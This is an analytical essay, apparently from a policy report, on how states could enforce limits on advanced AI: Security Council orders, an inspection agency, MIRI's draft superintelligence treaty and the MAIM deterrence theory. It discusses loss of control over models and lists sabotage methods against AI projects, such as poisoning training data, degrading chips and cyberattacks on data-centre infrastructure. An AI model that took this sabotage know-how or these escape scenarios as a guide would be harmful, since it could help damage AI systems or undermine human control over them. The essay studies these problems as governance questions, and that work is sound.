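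At a conference in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that the next day he asked the Security Council for common standards for advanced systems, shared methods of checking risks, and direct lines of communication between countries to prevent misunderstandings. States have no legal duty to answer either call. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

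### When the Council might act

The Council would find it easiest to act against a terrorist group that was using AI to design a pathogen, because no permanent member would want to protect the group. China has urged the Council to treat misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals as a priority, and India and Morocco share the concern. But an AI resolution that copied Resolution 1540's broad definition of a non-state actor might cover OpenAI or Alibaba, which could lead the United States or China to veto it.

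The Council could also issue an order against a weak state that hosted a reckless laboratory, if no permanent member protected that state. From 2006 to 2017 the Council voted unanimously for successive rounds of sanctions against North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed the next round, although North Korea had continued testing missiles. A small country with a large data centre might find a protector sooner, since its chips and customers would probably come from the United States or China.

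Even a state that a permanent member protects may face a Council order if the major powers make a deal. Russia had repeatedly vetoed resolutions on Syria's civil war. But after a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, it agreed with the United States on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and within two weeks the Council unanimously made the plan binding. The United States and China could use the Council in the same way to deal with an AI project in a third country that frightened them both. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Council's meeting. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

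A permanent member that had lost control of a model might itself want a Council order, because it would need other governments to shut down copies on their territory. Agreement could still take too long. Governments had a common interest in containing the coronavirus in 2020, but the United States and China argued over whether a resolution should mention the World Health Organization. The Council adopted its first resolution on the pandemic on 1 July, more than three months after the organisation had declared a pandemic.

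## Could a treaty with its own inspectors enforce limits on AI?

The Security Council usually starts debating a danger after it has appeared. States could instead agree on limits in advance in a treaty and create a body to check that everyone keeps them. They have already done this for nuclear and chemical weapons, and most proposed AI treaties borrow from those agreements.

### What inspectors can do about a violation

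Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material and compare the results with what a government has declared. If the figures do not match, the matter goes to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It then reports the finding to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's technical help, and the member states can suspend that state's membership rights.

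The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works in a similar way under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Syria then missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons, and in 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights. The OPCW could do little more by itself, because only the Security Council could have imposed binding sanctions, and Russia protected Syria there.

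North Korea's referral to the Council had a worse outcome. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent undeclared waste stores. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to both. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

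On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, which the following month only called on it to reconsider. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions five days later, thirteen years after the referral. The inspectors had detected the violation early, but they could not force North Korea to stop or the Council to act.

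### An agency for everyone or a club of chipmakers

In 2021 Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. Governments would still do most of the regulating, while the agency would coordinate them and enforce a few global "red lines". Chesterman acknowledged the comparison is imperfect, because nuclear programmes depend on scarce and well-defined materials, while "AI" covers a vast range of software. He later observed that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

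The idea of an agency has since gained support. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

A global agency would take time to build. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, points out that states needed more than ten years to negotiate the IAEA's statute, and suggests that a small group could act sooner by controlling chips. Chips are physical objects that governments can count, track and withhold, and very few companies can make the best ones. Western states did something similar during the Cold War when they coordinated an embargo on the Eastern Bloc through a committee called CoCom.

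An agreement among a small group of states could also lead to a larger one. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to work towards a global ban on chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. Baker would offer latecomers access to the most advanced AI systems if they accepted the limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear energy.

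Countries without leading laboratories could form a group too. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that middle powers stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them, until even the superpowers accept inspections. Much of this would be retorsion, though some of it could breach trade agreements. The United States could also press each member separately to leave.

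### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI believes that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer fifteen treaty articles with commentary. They present the text as an illustration and accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

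An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would supervise a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips and coordinate inspections. This is a large change from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It.

| | Earlier draft | Latest draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China, with others possible later |
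| How it decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Approving a challenge inspection | A majority | Both countries |
| Approving a monitored training run | The agency, whose silence for 30 days normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site, who must both agree |
| Reviewing an attack afterwards | A majority, with a report to all parties | Consensus, with no report required |

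Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, and the draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Frontier models already exceeded the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

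To enforce these limits, the parties would have to put every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so somebody with an undeclared cluster small enough to be legal could break the main limit only very slowly.

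Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a model that once needed 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and provides for interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Such research would be much harder to police than large buildings full of chips, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery.

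A party that suspects another of a violation may ask it for an explanation, which is due within five days. It may also request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous activity. If the Executive Council approves, the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. When the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage and military force.

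The treaty would remove a major legal obstacle to countermeasures, the difficulty of proving a breach. Under the general duty of due diligence, lawyers could argue for years over whether a home state had been careful enough. Under the treaty, a party that allowed a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would clearly be in breach, and every other party could probably respond as an injured state. The parties could also agree in advance which trade benefits a violator would lose.

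The consensus rule is the main weakness in the treaty's central institutions. In practice, it would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own laboratory or a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this. The Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it learned, and the parties would promise not to interfere with one another's surveillance satellites. Each superpower could then form its own view of the other's compliance, but it could do little about a violation without acting outside the Council.

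### Who may use force

Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is trying to develop superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain its aim and targets, and stop when the danger ends. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

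Under the draft, a party does not need prior approval to take a Protective Action. The Executive Council writes the rules and can recommend force, but a single party may judge that somebody is breaking them and attack. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unlawful.

The threshold for an attack is also lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a country that trained another DeepSeek-V3, although that model was nowhere near able to destroy humanity. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would also be the first to judge whether it was.

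Scher and colleagues reply that states facing extinction would use force regardless of any treaty. They argue that acknowledging this openly in the treaty strengthens deterrence and allows it to set conditions on the use of force. Without such terms, states would have to guess when others might attack. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that inspections and dispute settlement are meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments something else to do first. This is a good reason to create the inspections, but it does not show that the attacks would be lawful.

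MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that some people expect so much wealth and power from superintelligence that no threat will deter them, so others must make their projects impossible. But the wartime allies were fighting an enemy outside their alliance, whereas the two countries running this agreement would also be the ones best able to break it.

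### Can a treaty make these attacks lawful?

A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and the International Law Commission accepts that a state can consent to an act in advance. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if the assembly of its members' leaders approves. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed Cyprus's independence is closer to Article XII. It let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" alone if they could not agree on a joint response to a breach. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. Cyprus argued that the treaty did not permit force and would be invalid if it did. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops stayed.

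A party about to be bombed would almost certainly withdraw its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality. MIRI could answer that a promise in a treaty is firmer than an informal invitation and lasts until the state leaves the treaty. That argument works for inspections and sanctions but is much less persuasive for bombing, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, which no treaty can set aside.

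If Article XII conflicted with that norm, the whole agreement could be void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Article 44 rules out saving the rest by removing the offending clause, so the chip inspections and training limits would be void too. A court would probably avoid this by holding that Article XII permits only force that the UN Charter already allows, but then the article would add little. Scher and colleagues expect states to split the draft into several agreements. Putting Protective Actions in a separate agreement would protect the others.

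Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. This is a simpler obstacle to attacks on countries that never join. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by acquiring nuclear weapons. The parties to MIRI's agreement could refuse to sell chips to an outsider, but they could not give one another a new right to bomb it. If one of them did attack an outsider, Article XII would mainly record the parties' promise not to punish the attacker.

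The draft deals more firmly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty with states that leave. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and use that time to destroy its large chip clusters or send them abroad under supervision. It is still a party during those months, so the duty binds it. If it kept the clusters and left anyway, it would remain responsible for that breach, but the draft could not make a military attack on it lawful.

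MIRI's practical answer is to keep countries outside the treaty from getting the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Old chips wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink. Countries that joined would gain access to supervised computing power. Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which complicates the plan. But Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar. If the plan worked, the parties would seldom have a reason to attack an outsider.

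Charter obligations take priority under Article 103, so UN members' duty not to use force against one another prevails wherever Article XII would permit an unlawful attack. The parties also agree that a proper Protective Action is not aggression and gives nobody a reason to use force. Despite that agreement, the Security Council could still condemn the attack, and the victim would keep its right to defend itself.

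Article XII also invokes self-defence directly, which it says "may require pre-emptive actions". Self-defence requires an armed attack that has happened or is at least imminent, and training a model does not meet that test. Scher and colleagues cite UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet malware, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Of these, only the sanctions clearly had the Security Council's authority. The others show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The earlier draft describes its authors as "not well-versed in international law".

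The drafters' best legal argument would depend on how many states joined. A later agreement among the parties to a treaty can guide its interpretation. If nearly every UN member signed a text that treated the development of superintelligence as a ground for self-defence, that would be serious evidence that they now read Article 51 of the Charter that way. A pact between the United States and China alone would be weak evidence, however powerful they are.

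It would be safer to send every military Protective Action to the Security Council for approval. If the United States and China agreed that a third country's project was dangerous, the Council could authorise a strike even if that country had never joined the treaty, unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it. But Article XII matters most when the two leading powers disagree, especially when one suspects the other. Then neither the Security Council nor MIRI's Executive Council could act, and an attack by one nuclear power on the other would have little more legal basis than before the treaty.

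### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

MIRI does not expect states to adopt its draft all at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs before negotiating limits. Lee reports in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that the two countries agreed at their summit on 24 September 2026 to establish a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. The hotline is one of the early steps in MIRI's plan, but it falls far short of allowing Chinese inspectors into American laboratories.

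Other agreements of the period had no enforcement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

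President Trump, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Their one firm commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards.

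On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the government to promote an international ban, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit based on perplexity would account for better algorithms. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to cooperate. But he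 objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A treaty based on perplexity would have the same problems, and a government accused of a breach could dispute the measurement.

In September *Just Security* published an article by Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton on how international lawyers should answer AI leaders' "wakeup call". Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that there was little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, because the United States and China each believe they must outpace the other. He proposed a new international body to set standards for AI, partly modelled on standard-setting bodies in global finance. One such body, the Basel Committee,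 sets standards for banks but has no legal power over states and leaves national regulators to implement them. A similar body for AI could at least settle how to measure dangerous capabilities, which any later treaty would need.

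## Which approach is more likely to stop a real danger?

Agreed measures of dangerous capabilities would help only if someone acted on the results in time. States acting on their own usually move before the Security Council. According to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), regional or national sanctions accompany 90% of UN sanctions and often come first (70%). The Council can be quick when its permanent members agree, but it took thirteen years to sanction North Korea. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium noted in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) that the situation is frequently dire by the time the Council acts.

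Neither approach detects dangers reliably. Intelligence services can photograph a data centre and read a company's messages, but they may have to guess what an unreleased model can do. Inspectors could test the model, but only if the home state let them in. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI reported it.

### Five states judge one project

Acting fast is a disadvantage if the danger is not real. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all but may misjudge the step. It goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, which in a large group is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

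Suppose five states are watching a foreign AI project that is safe. Each judges it independently and has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so if each may attack on its own judgement, the chance of a mistaken attack is 41%. If all five must agree before any of them attacks, that chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Now suppose the project really is dangerous, and each of the five states independently has a 70% chance of recognizing this. At least one will recognize it 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), but all five will only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Rules that require two, three or four states to agree would catch the danger much more often than a rule requiring unanimity.

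| States that must judge the project dangerous | Chance of acting against a safe project | Chance of acting against a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 99.8% |
| At least two | 8% | 97% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ten out of a hundred suspected projects are dangerous, letting any state act would stop practically all ten but also lead to about 37 attacks on safe projects. A majority rule would stop about eight and lead to roughly one wrongful attack. Moving from majority rule to unilateral action therefore adds about 22 wrongful attacks for each extra dangerous project stopped. That might be justified if the danger is human extinction and the attacks only corrupt some files, but probably not if each attack is a missile strike on a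 nuclear power.

Real governments do not judge independently. If one of the five is the home state, it may oppose action whatever it believes about the project. If it does, the chance of acting against a real danger falls from 17% to zero when all five must agree. The chance is also zero under majority rule if the home state has a veto, as the United States and China do in the Security Council. Without a veto, three of the other four could outvote the home state, and the chance would be 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the same curse in reverse, because one pessimist can block a step that everyone else rightly supports. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, and better evidence would not prevent those.

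Governments may also make the same mistake. If all five rely on the same leaked test report, they will all be right or all be wrong. Every rule in the table would then have a 10% chance of wrongful action and a 70% chance of stopping a real danger, so a vote would only add delay.

Bostrom and colleagues found that majority voting came close to the best possible result in their model. But they concede that history does not clearly favour deferring to the group, since progress often came from people who defied their contemporaries. A state that must decide alone can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting when many others could have acted. For example, if four capable governments have seen much the same intelligence and held back, the fifth should doubt its own judgement that action is needed.

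Free riding works in the opposite direction. In the model behind the curse, states act whenever they think it would benefit everyone, but real states also consider their own costs. Suppose one country makes the chips that a dangerous project needs. Stopping sales would cost it $20 billion and spare each of five countries, itself included, $10 billion in expected damage. Together the five would gain $30 billion, but the chipmaking country would lose $10 billion, so it would keep selling. A treaty could make the others share the cost.

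States acting alone will therefore tend to do too much of what is cheap for them, such as secret sabotage, and too little of what is expensive, such as a chip embargo. An embargo also works better with more participants, because the target has fewer other suppliers, as Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*

### Deterrence by sabotage

A credible threat might stop a dangerous project before anyone has to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the leading AI powers already face such a threat from one another. A state that built superintelligence alone might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would disable the project before either could happen, and a state that expects this has a reason not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or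 MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe steps. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it secretly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data, or by making chips fail more often so that the finished model performs poorly. If that did not work, it could launch open cyberattacks to delete code or disable the cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then launch missile strikes on the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are likely to be unnecessary. As a last resort, the rival could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

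To keep such a dispute from becoming a war, states would explain in advance how they might respond, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They could also inspect one another's sites to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing company secrets.

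Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a nuclear attack is much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project. Early-warning systems can detect incoming missiles, whereas a state might hide an AI project underground or divide it among many sites. Rivals who found it might still be unable to tell how dangerous the model was. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have poor security against foreign spies. This is a good answer on whether rivals could find a project, but a weaker one on whether they could judge its danger, since OpenAI itself overlooked the Medicare intrusion for weeks.

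The red lines are also unclear. A country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's proposed treaty, fears that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years. They add that a vague threat can also deter. Their example is that American generals have indicated they might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas laboratories can hand research over to AI a little at a time, so there may be no day on which rivals could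 say that a laboratory had crossed the line.

The same nuclear threat is part of Wildeford and Delaney's objection about escalation. If China thought that sabotaging an American project might lead to nuclear war, it might prefer to risk American dominance. Its sabotage might also fail, or the United States might rebuild. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race for superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without MAIM. Agreed steps give a frightened government something milder to do first, and with each step it can warn its rival to stop. A rival that carries on must at least spend money on protection. Planned escalation therefore looks safer than improvised escalation, but an agreement not to race would be safer than either if states could verify it.

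Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later broke the argument into three parts and estimated the odds of each:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or force.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

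Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who relies on MAIM has to accept some risk of this kind.

Under MAIM, each rival still judges for itself, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Inspections could reduce it. If they cut each state's chance of misjudging a safe project from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of five states wrongly attacks would fall from 41% to 10%.

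The leading state could also give its rivals less reason to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for instance by writing respect for their sovereignty into its models' specifications. They acknowledge that a later government might break this promise and could gain enormously by doing so. But partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival unsure of American intentions may need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

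### What bombing did in Iraq and Iran

The worked example assumes that acting against a dangerous project stops it. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor gives reason to doubt this. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) gives a new history of Iraq's nuclear programme, using several new Iraqi sources. According to USC Dornsife, these included interviews with scientists who had worked on the programme, and the study called it "directionless and disorganized" before the attack.

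Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the bombing forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak. Iraq wanted the know-how for a later reactor better suited to this. Israel was therefore right to suspect Iraq's ambitions but wrong about Osirak's purpose, and its attack helped bring about the danger it feared. This is only one case, and Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which might have led it to seek a bomb anyway.

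Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that is just beginning may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, but one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent. In AI, the United States and China clearly belong to the second group.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did more physical damage. David Albright's research group assessed that they severely reduced Iran's ability to make centrifuges and the gas that goes into them, Iran International reported. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons but that it could rebuild, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at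 a few months, but the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years.

The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026, they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which could in theory make about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They had also lost track of more than eight tonnes of less enriched material.

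Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites after the first strikes, but the IAEA stopped verification under Iran's safeguards agreement after the attacks of February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that September but no other facility, as Arab News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Three months into the second war, the IAEA had made no major change to its assessment of the nuclear programme, according to The Korea Times (2026).

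The bombing was only one reason inspectors lost access. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran halted a new inspection agreement after UN sanctions returned in September 2025. But Iran has called normal safeguards "legally untenable" under threats and attacks, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, and has accused the United States and Israel of using inspectors' findings as cover for bombing. A home state would have the same reason to refuse inspections of its AI laboratories if it expected them to help foreign powers choose targets.

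### The record of sanctions and inspectors

Sanctions often fail too. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and officials, divided each UN sanctions regime into episodes with a main purpose or a particular set of measures. It judged 22% of the 63 episodes between 1991 and 2013 effective. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions succeeded 10% of the time when they aimed to change the target's behaviour, but 27% of the time when they aimed to limit what the target could do or to signal disapproval.

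In another database of almost 200 cases, which includes sanctions that states imposed outside the UN, about one in three succeeded. This doesn't show that states do better without the UN, because the two projects define success differently and the Council often takes up the hardest cases. The Council also never uses sanctions alone. United Nations University found that diplomacy accompanied 97% of its sanctions and the use or threat of force 62%, so it is hard to know how much the sanctions themselves contributed.

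For AI, the results favour withholding chips over frightening a government into changing its policy, since a chip embargo can limit what a laboratory does even if its government refuses to give in. They also favour specific demands, such as suspending one training run. But Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that the success rate of sanctions came close to half only when trade between the two sides exceeded 10% of the target's economy. No single country trades that much with the United States, so other countries would need a large coalition to put serious economic pressure on it.

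Inspections in Iraq failed before 1991 and worked well afterwards. In the 1980s, the IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared and missed the secret weapons programme. The extent of the programme surprised inspectors after the Gulf War, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The Security Council then gave them the right to search anywhere. They dismantled the nuclear programme and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions before leaving in 1998.

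UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded later that month. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had been right, and several powerful governments with large intelligence services had shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had revived the programme.

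Inspections in Iraq are the best evidence for central enforcement, but their success also depended on force. Iraq accepted inspectors in 1991 because it had lost a war, and let them back in 2002 because the United States was threatening another. Nobody could put such pressure on the United States or China over an AI laboratory. Each would have to agree to inspections because it wanted to inspect the other.

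### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments run nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies train most frontier models. A home state could therefore stop a dangerous training run without giving up a weapon of its own, and as quickly as the US government cut off Anthropic's two models in June 2026. Companies would also lose less from a limit if it applied to their competitors too, which favours a common rule. Acting alone is riskier because a rival may mistake a commercial project for a government's bid for power. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

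A trained model, unlike a centrifuge, can survive a bombing if somebody has a copy elsewhere. This favours acting alone before a dangerous model spreads, when one state acting quickly might stop it. Afterwards, it favours a binding order to all states, because every country with a copy on its territory has to cooperate and a single refusal could leave the model running. Secret action can also make things worse. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could probably steal American models to keep up, but stealing a dangerous one would create another copy that somebody could misuse or lose control of.

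Because the same data centre can run a customer service chatbot or train a system for cyberattacks, outsiders are more likely to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. If five states each judged independently, and each one's chance of making that mistake rose from 10% to 25%, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would rise from 41% to 76%. Inspectors with access to the computers could tell the two uses apart more reliably than states relying on satellite images, so dual use strongly favours central enforcement.

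Rapid progress in AI is the best reason for states to act alone. The Security Council took ten months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA referred its nuclear programme, and a laboratory could finish a dangerous model in that time. But rapid progress reduces what a strike can achieve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a laboratory that lost its data centre could reach the same capability a year later with a third of the chips. A treaty could partly make up for the slowness of collective action by letting inspectors order a 30-day pause while its members decided what to do, but states would have to agree to this before the emergency.

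## Which approach is more legitimate?

An inspector's order to pause a training run is of little use if governments think the inspector had no right to give it. Legal power to give an order does not guarantee that others will accept it, and states have sometimes defended acts they had no legal power to take, most famously NATO's war over Kosovo.

### Illegal but legitimate

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. Nineteen countries took part in the 78-day campaign. According to Brookings (2007), it met neither of the UN Charter's exceptions to the ban on force. It was not self-defence, because the people in danger were citizens of the country under attack. The Security Council had not authorised it, because Russia had made clear it would veto authorisation. But when Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing,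 only China and Namibia voted with it, and twelve members voted against.

The independent Kosovo Commission, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham, concluded in 2000 that the bombing campaign had been "illegal but legitimate". It considered the campaign justified because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

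In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define legitimacy more exactly, as the right to rule. When an institution has this right, others have a reason to comply with its decisions even if they dislike them. An institution can have the right to rule without being fully just. Whether people believe it has that right is a separate question, but it matters in practice because governments seldom cooperate with an enforcer they consider illegitimate.

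Five tests, some of them adapted from Buchanan and Keohane, help to compare the two ways of enforcing limits on AI:

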